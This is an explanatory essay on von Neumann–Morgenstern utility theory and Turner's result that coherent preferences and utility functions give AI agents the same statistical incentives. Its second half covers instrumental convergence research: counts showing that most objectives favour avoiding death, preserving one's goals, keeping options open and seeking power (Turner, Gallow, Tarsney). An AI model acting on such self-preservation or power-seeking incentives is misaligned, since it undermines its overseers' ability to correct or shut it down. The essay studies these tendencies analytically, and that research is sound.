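# Specifying preferences or specifying a utility function: whether an AI agent gets the same incentives

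## The question, and the theorem that links preferences to utility

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions according to the results it expects from them. A designer can specify which results are better in two broad ways. The designer can write a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible result, and build the agent to make that number as high as it can. Or the designer can supply preferences, which are judgments of the form "this result is better than that one" and may come from the designer or from many other people. Philosophers and economists worked out how preferences relate to utilities in the first half of the twentieth century, with human choosers in mind. For designers choosing between the two methods, the same theory bears on whether an AI agent gets different incentives from preferences than from a utility function.

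Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (2021) that, in theory, "coherent preferences and utility functions have the exact same statistical incentives." Preferences are coherent if they satisfy the four axioms of a 1940s theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the "VNM" of the title. Turner's argument relies mainly on this theorem. In practice, he expected the incentives to differ. For example, a designer might specify a utility function that is linear over state features, which means a weighted sum of measured properties of the world. The designer might instead elicit preferences by asking people which of two states of the world they prefer, then use behavioural cloning, which trains a model to copy the recorded answers.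 Turner wrote that these two methods "will probably tend to produce different incentives."

Turner proved the theoretical part of that answer, but he gave no proof or experiment for the practical part, which takes up three sentences in a list of implications. He stated flatly that specifying preferences and specifying a utility function will differ in practice, but he was cautious about his own example. The practical part is also the one a designer would act on. To see how both parts could be true, one needs to know exactly what the theorem equates.

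### Outcomes, lotteries and rewards

A program books holidays for one traveller, who can go to Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff. (The cities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015); the booking program is an addition.) Each destination is an *outcome*, which is the general term for anything an agent's preferences range over. Turner used the term broadly, to include states of the world, histories of a universe and pieces of fruit. For an AI agent, the usual candidates are a state of the world, a history of the agent's observations, and a history of both its observations and its actions. The choice among these matters because Turner concluded, for example, that coherence over histories of observations and actions gives no basis for predicting what an agent will do.

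Most actions lead to an outcome only with some probability, so the theory needs *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A waiting-list ticket that takes the traveller to Cardiff with probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves her with Amsterdam, is a lottery. So is a confirmed seat to Bangkok, which has a single certain outcome. The outcomes of a lottery can themselves be lotteries. Abram Demski's Alignment Forum wiki entry on the theorem includes this in its definition of a gamble, where an outcome is a gamble and so is a probability distribution over any finite set of gambles.

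A *preference ordering* is a relation that specifies, for each pair of lotteries the agent can compare, which one the agent rates at least as highly as the other. The agent is indifferent if it rates each at least as highly as the other, and if this is true of only one lottery, the agent strictly prefers that one.

A *utility function* u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L that gives outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂ and so on is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

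EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

The function represents an agent's preferences if, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility and is indifferent when the two are equal. Utilities are not amounts of money, even when the prizes are. For example, a gamble in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* pays $100 with probability 0.5, $300 with probability 0.3 and $200 with probability 0.2, an average of $180. Someone can rationally prefer a certain $170 to this gamble, because an extra dollar may add less utility for her the more dollars she already has. A utility function can represent that preference.

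AI researchers often work instead with a *reward function*, which assigns numbers to single states, or to transitions from one state to the next, and adds them up over time. It is therefore a restricted kind of utility function over histories. Suppose the program books two weeks of holiday, and the traveller would rather spend one week in Bangkok and one in Cardiff, in either order, than two weeks in the same city. If each week earns a fixed reward that depends on the city, the total for the mixed fortnight is the average of the totals for the two unmixed ones, so it cannot exceed both. No assignment of rewards to cities can therefore represent this preference, though a utility function over whole fortnights can. A reward on transitions, such as a bonus for each change of city, would also work here, but a preference that depends on more of the past, such as visiting no city more than three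 times in ten years, needs a state description that includes a count of past visits.

### Two meanings of "incentive"

In everyday use, an agent has an incentive to do whatever is best under its objective in its circumstances. Given the objective's numerical values and the environment, that incentive can be calculated. Turner's "statistical incentives" instead concern what is best under *most* objectives in some class.

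The holiday program shows the difference. Suppose it must first buy either a non-refundable ticket to Amsterdam or a ticket to an airport from which the traveller can still go on to Bangkok or Cardiff. The utilities 0, 0.75 and 1 can be assigned to the three cities in six ways. Bangkok or Cardiff has the highest utility in four of them, which makes the connecting airport the right first move, and Amsterdam has the highest in the other two. So there is a statistical incentive, four to two, to keep both onward flights open. That count doesn't depend on the traveller's own preferences. If she likes Amsterdam best, the incentive in the everyday sense is to buy the Amsterdam ticket at once.

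Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) applied this kind of count to reward functions by permuting which states get which rewards. It looked for environments in which most permutations of every reward function favour the same behaviour. In one toy environment, the agent can enter a state that represents the end of its activity, and the 2019 paper showed that at least half of the permutations make it best to avoid that state. Turner and Tadepalli raised this lower bound to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They also remarked that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one state-based reward function in a million would make it best for the character to die immediately.

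Both meanings matter to the comparison between preferences and utility functions. For a single objective, the equivalence follows almost immediately from the theorem, because if a utility function represents a set of preferences, the best option under one is also the best under the other. Turner's own contribution was to extend the equivalence to the statistical meaning, by matching each relabelling of a preference ordering with the same relabelling of its utility function. His practical example also concerns tendencies, but over a different class, the objectives that a given method of specification could plausibly produce. A designer would want to know what most of those objectives favour, and a method does not produce all relabellings of an objective with equal ease.

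### The four axioms

Preferences are coherent if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

*Completeness* requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Given a confirmed seat to Bangkok and the waiting-list ticket to Cardiff, the traveller must prefer one or be indifferent between them. How demanding this is depends on the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says completeness seems reasonable for a set of investment portfolios, but much less so for a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. It also depends on what "preference" means. In the economists' theory of revealed preference, a preference is simply a choice, so anyone who has to choose satisfies completeness automatically. But if a preference is a judgment about which option is better, the person may not have one.

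*Transitivity* requires, for example, that if the traveller rates Bangkok at least as highly as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as highly as Bangkok, then she rates Cardiff at least as highly as Amsterdam. The standard defence is that a person with circular preferences would trade an Amsterdam ticket for one to Bangkok, trade that for one to Cardiff, and then pay to get her original Amsterdam ticket back.

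*Continuity* requires that no outcome be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. If the traveller ranks Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff, there must be some mixture of Amsterdam and Cardiff that she finds as good as Bangkok. People often resist this requirement when the bad outcome is terrible. Many say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. But the encyclopedia's entry points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death.

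*Independence* requires that the choice between two lotteries not depend on a part they share. Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and must choose one of them before a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, she goes to the city she chose, and if it lands tails, she goes to Amsterdam either way. She should still choose Cardiff, since her choice has no effect if the coin lands tails. Independence is the axiom of the four that people most famously violate, in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Many of them stand by their answers after hearing the objection.

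Completeness and transitivity let the agent rank the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity gives each outcome in between a definite position, set by the probability at which a lottery between the best and worst outcomes is equally good. Independence means that replacing a lottery's prize with an equally good one doesn't change how much the agent values the lottery, so gambles can be compared by their average utilities.

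### From preferences to numbers

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another by the risks they will take to get the preferred one. This procedure is called the standard gamble.

The traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest and Cardiff highest, so we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery at p = 0.95 but keeps Bangkok at p = 0.5, so by continuity she is indifferent at some value in between. In the encyclopedia's version of the example, that value is 0.75. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so u(Bangkok) = 0.75. Another traveller with the same ranking might be indifferent at p = 0.1, which would mean she finds Bangkok only slightly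 better than Amsterdam.

The calculation treats the lottery as worth its expected utility. The axioms require a coherent agent to value lotteries this way, as two more tickets show. Ticket M leads to Bangkok with probability 0.6 and to Amsterdam with probability 0.4. Ticket N leads to Cardiff or Amsterdam at even odds. The traveller has never compared the two tickets. But she regards Bangkok as exactly as good as a 0.75 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so by independence she can replace Bangkok in ticket M with that lottery. M then amounts to a 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. This step also assumes that she cares only about the final probabilities, and not about the number of draws it takes to reach them. N offers the same two prizes with a higher chance of Cardiff, 0.5, so she must prefer N.

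Expected utility gives the same ranking, 0.45 against 0.5, because an outcome's utility on this scale is the probability of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, that the agent would accept in exchange for it. The same argument works for any finite number of outcomes. Replace each prize oᵢ in a lottery with its equivalent chance u(oᵢ) of the best outcome, and the lottery becomes a single chance of the best outcome, equal to p₁·u(o₁) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ), which is the formula for expected utility. An agent that prefers better odds of the best outcome therefore ranks lotteries by expected utility, even if it was never given a utility function.

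### From numbers to preferences, and how much freedom is left

The theorem is an "if and only if", and the converse is the easier direction. If we assign any numbers to outcomes as utilities and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, all four axioms follow from arithmetic. Completeness holds because any two numbers can be compared, and transitivity holds because "at least as large as" is transitive. For continuity, suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 0.75 and 1. A mixture of the best and worst that puts probability (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75 on the best has the same expected utility as the middle outcome, and the same formula works for any three utilities in order as long as the highest and lowest differ. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion multiplies both expected utilities by the same positive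 factor and adds the same amount to both, which cannot reverse which is larger.

So a designer who writes 0, 0.75 and 1 into the booking program gives it the same instruction as a designer who supplies all of the traveller's coherent preferences over lotteries. For example, the program might have to choose between a confirmed seat to Bangkok and a place on the Cardiff waiting list, with Amsterdam as the fallback if the list doesn't clear. Both versions of the program would join the list if its probability of clearing were 0.8, and take the seat if it were 0.7.

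The numbers are not quite unique. If the traveller's scale had run from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have come out at 4, still three-quarters of the way up. This second function, 4u + 1, leads to the same choices, with ticket M now scoring 2.8 and ticket N scoring 3. In general, if u represents a set of preferences, then so does a·u + b for any constant b and any positive a, and no other function does. This is called uniqueness up to a positive affine transformation. It holds because the standard gamble fixes the ratios of differences in utility. Once the two ends of the scale have their numbers, the indifference probability of 0.75 determines Bangkok's number.

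The zero point and unit size of a utility function therefore have no meaning. Multiplying every utility by a thousand does not give an expected-utility maximiser a stronger wish for anything. The ratio between two differences does have meaning. For example, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on every admissible scale. Different people's scales also have no common unit. Two travellers can share all their preferences, including the indifference at 0.75, even if one loves Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option. Adding their utilities together requires a further assumption about how the scales line up, and anyone who pools many people's preferences to train one system makes such an assumption, knowingly or not.

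### Why a ranking is not enough

If the traveller has only ranked the three cities, without comparing lotteries over them, any numbers in the right order represent that ranking. For example, the utilities could be 0, 0.1 and 1, or 0, 0.9 and 1. Economists call such a function *ordinal* because it represents only the order. The function from the standard gamble is *cardinal* because it also represents the relative sizes of the gaps in utility.

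An ordinal utility function is enough for an agent that never faces risk, but not for the booking program. The program might have to choose between a confirmed seat to Bangkok and an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of 0.5. If Bangkok's utility is 0.1, the program chooses the gamble, and if it is 0.9, the program chooses the seat. Both utility functions fit everything the traveller has told the program, but they lead to different bookings.

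Turner's proof concerns preferences over lotteries, but the preferences elicited in his example are over states of the world. If people have answered only questions about sure outcomes, even a complete and consistent set of answers determines only how those outcomes are ranked. What the agent does under risk then depends on something else, such as how a training method turns comparisons into numbers.

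### What the theorem leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that a coherent agent behaves *as if* it were maximising the expectation of some utility function, but the axioms don't specify how the agent chooses. It may calculate expected utilities, look up comparisons in a long table, or follow habits that happen to be consistent with one another. The mechanism doesn't affect the equivalence of incentives, because all three kinds of agent choose alike wherever their preferences agree. It does matter to a designer, who has to implement the preferences somehow, because two implementations that agree on every case the designer has checked may differ on one the designer hasn't.

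The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. It covers a ticket with a printed chance of 0.8, but not a booking program that must estimate for itself whether the waiting list will clear. In 1954 Leonard Savage addressed much of this problem with a further set of axioms, for preferences between acts whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world. Preferences that satisfy these axioms determine a probability function, which represents the agent's beliefs, and a utility function that is again unique up to a positive affine transformation. The link between preferences and utility therefore still holds when the agent estimates the probabilities itself, but an observer who infers its utilities from its choices must now infer its probabilities too. For example, a program that declines the waiting list may assign a low utility to Cardiff or a low probability to the list clearing.

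### Three differences inside one example

The two descriptions can be interchangeable in theory and still differ in practice, as Turner expects, because the theorem links a utility function to the *complete* set of corresponding preferences over lotteries. Outside toy problems, no designer has either. The standard gamble requires a list of every outcome and an indifference probability for each one between the worst and the best. With three cities, that means finding one number, but nobody could list every outcome for an agent acting in the world. Designers therefore rely on shortcuts, and Turner's example compares two that differ in three respects.

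One is the form the function may take. Suppose the booking program describes every trip by its price, its hours of flying and the average temperature at the destination, and its utility function is a weighted sum of the three. Two trips that match on all three measures then get the same utility, even if the traveller prefers one of them, and no choice of weights can change that. A model that learns from her answers need not have this limit.

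The source of the information also differs. A designer who specifies a linear function chooses the features and usually the weights, so the function reflects what the designer thought of. Elicited preferences reflect what the respondents knew, noticed and cared about when they answered, as well as their mistakes.

The two systems also use the information differently. An agent with a utility function searches for the action that scores highest. A cloned model gives the response that a person would probably have given, and copying by itself does not make it search for anything. Turner did not spell out how cloned preferences would guide behaviour. Some other procedure might search for the states that the model predicts people would prefer, and the system as a whole would then still be optimising.

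The three differences can be separated. A designer can fit the weights of a linear function to people's answers, which changes the source of the information but not the form of the function. A designer can also train a flexible model on the same answers and have a planner maximise its output, so that people supply the information but the agent still optimises. If somebody built both of Turner's agents and they behaved differently, as he predicts, the cause could be the weighted sum, the respondents or the imitation, and none of these is a difference between coherent preferences and utility functions as such.

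## Why coherent preferences and utility functions favour the same actions

Turner proved that coherent preferences and utility functions have the same statistical incentives by counting relabellings for each and showing that the counts agree. An example with three outcomes is enough to show every step.

### Counting in Pac-Man

In the video game Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze and avoids ghosts. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli cut the game down to one position. If Pac-Man goes left, he runs into a ghost and dies. If he goes right, he can go on to a cherry or an apple. Suppose a utility function assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. The same three numbers fit the three outcomes in six ways:

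| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Two assignments make death best and four make survival best, as in the holiday program's choice of airport. This ratio does not depend on the particular numbers. In any assignment that makes death strictly best, swapping death's number with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. The resulting assignments are all different, because each swap can be undone and the two swaps put the top number on different fruits. So for every assignment that makes death strictly best, at least two make survival best.

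Ties reduce the number of assignments but don't change the ratio. The numbers 10, 5 and 5 can be assigned in only three distinct ways, one favouring death and two favouring survival. The numbers 10, 10 and 0 can also be assigned in three ways. One favours survival, and the other two make death as good as the better fruit.

The *orbit* of a utility function is the set of all its relabellings. A statistical incentive to go right means that in every orbit, more utility functions favour right than left.

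### Relabelling a preference ordering

A preference ordering has no numbers to swap, so Turner defined its relabellings through lotteries. Let φ be a permutation of the outcomes, which maps each outcome to exactly one outcome and no two to the same one. Relabelling a lottery moves each outcome's probability to the outcome φ maps it to. If φ swaps death and the cherry, a lottery with a 0.6 chance of death and a 0.4 chance of the apple becomes one with a 0.6 chance of the cherry and still a 0.4 chance of the apple.

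Write L ≺ M when the agent strictly prefers lottery M to lottery L. The relabelled ordering ≺φ then follows this rule:

L ≺φ M if and only if φ(L) ≺ φ(M)

The relabelled agent ranks two lotteries the way the original agent ranks their relabelled versions. For example, if the relabelling swaps death and the cherry, and the original agent prefers death to the cherry, then the relabelled agent prefers the cherry to death. The orbit of ≺ is the set of all orderings that some permutation produces in this way.

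Turner's Lemma 3 shows that if u represents a coherent ordering ≺, then the relabelled function u′(oᵢ) = u(φ(oᵢ)) represents the relabelled ordering ≺φ.

1. By the definition, L ≺φ M exactly when φ(L) ≺ φ(M).
2. Since u represents ≺, this holds exactly when φ(L) has a lower expected utility under u than φ(M) has.
3. The lottery φ(L) gives outcome φ(oᵢ) with probability pᵢ, so its expected utility under u is p₁·u(φ(o₁)) + … + pₙ·u(φ(oₙ)). Since u(φ(oᵢ)) is just u′(oᵢ), this sum is also the expected utility of L under u′. The same goes for M.
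4. So L ≺φ M exactly when L has a lower expected utility under u′ than M has, which is what it means for u′ to represent ≺φ.

We can check this with the lottery above. The original utilities were 10, 5 and 0. The swap gives death a utility of 5 under u′ and leaves the apple at 0, so the lottery's expected utility under u′ is 0.6 × 5 = 3. The relabelled lottery has a 0.6 chance of the cherry, so its expected utility under u is also 3.

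The lemma also shows that relabelling never makes coherent preferences incoherent, because the relabelled ordering still has a utility function.

### Why the proportions are equal

Lemma 3 pairs each relabelled ordering with a relabelled utility function. The proportions agree only if this pairing is one to one. It might not be, because many utility functions represent the same preferences, so two functions in one orbit might represent the same ordering. Six functions could then correspond to only five orderings, and four out of six would be the wrong fraction for the orderings.

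Two different utility functions in the same orbit cannot represent the same ordering. Suppose v and w belong to the same orbit and represent the same ordering. Then w = a·v + b for some positive a, because utility functions are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Relabelling changes which outcome has which value but not the set of values, so v and w have the same highest value H and the same lowest value h. Therefore a·H + b = H and a·h + b = h. Subtracting gives a·(H − h) = H − h. If H is greater than h, then a = 1 and b = 0, so v and w are the same function. If H equals h, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes and the orbit has only one member, so v and w are again the same function.

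The scale factor a must be positive, because a negative one reverses the preferences. In the Pac-Man table, for example, the functions 10, 5, 0 and 0, 5, 10 represent opposite preferences. Each is ten minus the other, which is a shift of ten and a scale factor of −1.

Each preference ordering in an orbit corresponds to exactly one utility function in the matching orbit, and the two favour the same options. If two-thirds of the utility functions favour going right, so do two-thirds of the orderings. The same holds for any other proportion, so a proof that an orbit of utility functions splits evenly between two options also proves that the matching orbit of orderings does. Results about orderings also carry over to utility functions, because every utility function determines a coherent ordering.

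### Procedures that can be retargeted

Real agents seldom find the best available action. Turner and Tadepalli therefore extended the counting argument to any decision procedure with a parameter θ, which might be a utility function, a reward function, or a number that has nothing to do with goals. Let Θ be the set of permitted parameters, and let f(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure selects an outcome in the set X. The procedure favours B over A if f(B | θ) is greater than f(A | θ). In the Pac-Man case, A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple.

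By their Definition 3.5, a procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for every orbit, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for each parameter θᴬ in the orbit that favours A:

- With the parameter φᵢ·θᴬ, the procedure favours B, for every i.
- Every φᵢ·θᴬ belongs to Θ.
- Different permutations never give the same result, so φᵢ·θᴬ differs from φⱼ·θ* whenever i and j differ, even if θ* is another parameter in the orbit that favours A.

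By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. The proof generalises the Pac-Man argument. Suppose k members of the orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations maps them to k members that favour B, since a permutation maps different parameters to different parameters. The third condition ensures that these n sets don't overlap, so at least n·k members favour B.

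For an agent that maximises utility in Pac-Man, n = 2, with the two swaps already described. Turner and Tadepalli also considered the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player can jump or move down, left, right or up. For an agent that takes whichever first action has the highest immediate reward, n = 4, so at least four times as many rewardings favour one of the other actions as favour going down.

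The theorem applies even to procedures with nothing resembling a goal. One such procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and selects death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Swapping 1 for any of the other five numbers changes the choice to survival, so n = 5. Another procedure ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random, so the probability of survival is always two-thirds. It trivially meets the definition of retargetability because no parameter favours death. A procedure that always selects death is not retargetable.

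For procedures that do not maximise utility, the match between preferences and utility functions holds only if the procedure depends solely on what the preferences determine, not on the scale of the numbers. Suppose an agent selects each outcome with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its utility. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for death, the cherry and the apple, it selects death about 99% of the time. Dividing every utility by 20 leaves the preferences unchanged but lowers death's probability to about 42%. It also changes the orbit count, from four of the six relabellings favouring survival to all six. A designer who gave such an agent only preferences would therefore leave part of its behaviour unspecified.

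Requiring Θ to contain every relabelled parameter is also restrictive in practice, because most ways of specifying an objective can express only some of that objective's relabellings.

### What counts as an outcome

The size of the multiplier depends on what the agent has preferences about. Turner showed this with an agent that sees a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning the image stays fixed whatever it does afterwards, but if it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control of the image.

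In this example, the image has four pixels and the episode lasts three steps. A state consists of the image and whether the agent is alive. The table compares the two first moves under three definitions of an outcome.

| Outcomes are | Available after pixel 1 | Available after pixel 2 | Share of each orbit that rates pixel 2 at least as highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories of observations | 1 | 16 | at least 16/17 |
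| Final states | 1 | 7 | at least 7/8 |
| Histories of observations and actions | 16 | 16 | at least 1/2, and the same for pixel 1 |

With *histories of observations*, an agent that dies sees only the frozen image. A surviving agent has two more flips with four options each, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible histories. The dead agent's history can be swapped with any of these, so the multiplier is 16. Turner called instrumental convergence strong in this setting, and it grows quickly with the length of the episode. Over ten steps, the surviving agent would have 262,144 possible histories.

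With *state-based objectives*, many of those histories lead to the same result. Flipping pixel 3 and then pixel 4 leaves the same image as flipping them in the opposite order, and flipping either one twice restores the original image. The sixteen histories therefore end in seven different images. If the agent stays in its final state, its long-run average reward depends only on that state, so the multiplier is 7. A longer episode adds little to the multiplier, because four pixels can make only sixteen images. This is why Turner described the convergence as moderate.

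When utility is defined over *histories of observations and actions*, the dead agent's remaining moves also count. It can still press any of four buttons at each of the two remaining steps, and each sequence of presses is a separate outcome even though the presses have no effect. Each first move is therefore followed by sixteen possible histories. Swapping the two sets of sixteen turns every utility function that favours pixel 1 into one that favours pixel 2, and vice versa, so equal numbers of utility functions favour each pixel. Turner concluded that there is no instrumental convergence here, and that optimal behaviour for a typical utility function of this kind would look like random twitching.

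A small change to the observations, adding a record of the agent's last action to each one, can move an agent from the top row of the table to the bottom one. A history of observations then contains everything that a history of observations and actions does, so the strong convergence disappears.

Each row holds for both coherent preferences and utility functions. But comparing across rows can show a difference that the method of specification didn't cause. Suppose one designer elicits preferences over final states and another writes a utility function over histories of observations. Their agents could face different statistical incentives purely because the two specifications cover different kinds of outcomes. Turner's practical example avoids this problem, at least in theory, because preferences over world states and a utility function linear over state features both concern states.

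### From a count to an expectation

Four of the six relabellings favour survival, but this gives survival a two-thirds probability of being favoured only if the relabellings are equally probable. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals might assume they are, but a game designer who wants a character that eats fruit will not. For that designer, the probability that Pac-Man seeks death is the combined probability of the two relabellings that make death best, which can be far below one-third.

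Turner described coherence as Bayesian evidence that the agent prefers to stay alive, in situations his theorems cover, but did not claim that it makes survival certain. The strength of this evidence depends on what else the agent might be. If all six assignments are equally probable, a coherent Pac-Man survives with probability 2/3. A Pac-Man that tosses a coin between left and right survives with probability 1/2, so learning that Pac-Man is coherent rather than a coin-tosser makes survival somewhat more likely. But a procedure that picks uniformly among the three final outcomes also survives with probability 2/3, so coherence provides no evidence of survival when that procedure is the alternative.

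In 2018, Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general objection to inferring goals from coherence. A robot that twitches on the floor maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history the robot produces and 0 to every other history, so its behaviour is coherent. The same construction works for any behaviour, so knowing that a system maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour. Nor does it show that the system is goal-directed in the intuitive sense of accumulating resources or pursuing a similar result across different situations. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, argues that this reasoning is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

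Shah's construction relies on outcomes that are whole histories, like those in the bottom row of the pixel table, and fails if outcomes are coarser. Suppose Pac-Man chooses the cherry over the apple, the apple over death, and death over the cherry. No utility function over the three final outcomes fits those strict preferences, because they form a cycle. They become coherent only if an outcome also includes which options he had and which one he took. Coherence therefore rules out some behaviour once the outcomes are fixed and coarse enough, but the axioms don't determine which outcomes an agent cares about. This is true of both preferences and utility functions, since a coherent preference for one exact history of twitches is as easy to define as the utility function that represents it.

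Katja Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She agreed that any sequence of behaviour could be coherent, but argued that this concerns logical possibility, whereas a forecast depends on which behaviours become more or less probable. She also argued that coherence constrains an agent's internal preferences and beliefs as well as its visible behaviour. An observer may be able to interpret an agent's behaviour as coherent even though the agent's preferences and beliefs conflict by its own standards.

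One of her examples is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership. The program buys a basic membership at $5 a week, then upgrades to one at $7 that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the classes that justified the upgrade. If the program cares about the quality of the membership and the user's money but has weighed them inconsistently, it has a reason to change, and its makers and users have a similar reason to change it. An observer could instead suppose that the program wanted this exact sequence of purchases.

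Grace guessed that such corrections usually leave an agent close to where it started, but less wasteful. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. Since conflicting efforts cancel out, a more consistent agent would on average pursue its goals more forcefully. Grace did not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and noted that humans are still incoherent about Allais's choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts Shah's logical point, since an agent could rate whatever history it produces above all the others.

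The dispute is mainly over what the agent cares about at the start. Shah has said that the argument works if one assumes that the agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple, but he thinks this assumption already contains the goal-directedness. Grace expected AI systems with anything like preferences to start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. The two largely agree about what the theorem implies. The remaining question is what real AI systems care about, which can't be deduced from a coherence theorem.

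Grace's reply bears on the equivalence because it concerns agents that are not yet coherent. No utility function matches the gym program's conflicting preferences, so Lemma 3 doesn't apply to them. If the program resolves the conflict, the lemma applies to the resulting preferences, but the original preferences don't determine what those will be.

### Agents with random goals

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make instrumental convergence central to debates about AI risk, listed several means he expected most intelligent agents to pursue, including preserving themselves and their goals, improving their cognition and acquiring resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this list on Sia, an ideally rational agent with random desires. In his model, a number represents how much Sia desires each way the world could be. The numbers are independent and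 have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it.

Gallow proved that in any one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. This is compatible with the Pac-Man count. Pac-Man has three complete plans, one ending in death, one at the cherry and one at the apple. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be preferred. But two of the three plans start by going right. Pac-Man goes left only if he prefers death to both fruits, and the probability of that is one-third if the utilities of the three outcomes come from the same distribution.

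Gallow found the same effect in a game where each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Only one plan takes the first prize, and all the others begin by waiting, so Sia is biased towards waiting. This bias appears even though Gallow's outcomes record Sia's choices, as the outcomes in the bottom row of the pixel table do. But Sia has no more choices once the game ends, whereas Turner's dead agent can still press buttons, and each press makes a new outcome.

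A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk death. Gallow imagined an agent, Sia, who can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, so most of the available plans begin with roulette. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution and she commits to a plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

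Sia is also biased towards preserving her own desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will certainly choose *a*. Keeping them lets her choose the better of two possible worlds, while changing them leads to a third. If the utilities of the three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, by the same reasoning as in Pac-Man.

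The remaining bias favours acts that leave less to chance, and it too arises only if desires are normally distributed. An act's expected utility is an average over its possible results, and an average varies less than a single result. An act with one certain result is therefore more likely to come out best, though it is also more likely to come out worst. Gallow illustrated this with three acts that Sia would choose with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and he stressed that an act can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few would choose either.

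All of this concerns how much randomly chosen goals favour power or survival. It doesn't affect the equivalence between coherent preferences and utility functions, because Sia maximises expected utility. If Gallow had instead drawn coherent preference orderings at random, giving each the combined probability of the utility functions that represent it, every figure would have been the same.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defended the claim that most goals favour power. He made weaker assumptions about random goals than Gallow did. He assumed that every relabelling of a utility function is equally probable, that no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent to everything. He then measured an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about.

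On the simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1 and will accept a small risk to reach it. Survival often fits the simplest definition, because a living agent can usually do nothing and so produce whatever would happen after its death.

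Real options are rarely nested so neatly, since most choices close off something. Tarsney therefore also compared sets after relabelling, so that one position counts as more powerful if it contains a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, and something more. This is close to what happens in Pac-Man, where going right offers two copies of the single option on the left. With only one copy, an agent may be no more likely to choose the more powerful position. Suppose going up gives outcomes o₁, o₂ and o₃ with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping o₁ and o₂ turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers more power. But an agent goes up if it prefers o₁ to o₂ and down if it prefers o₂ to o₁, and the two preferences are equally probable.

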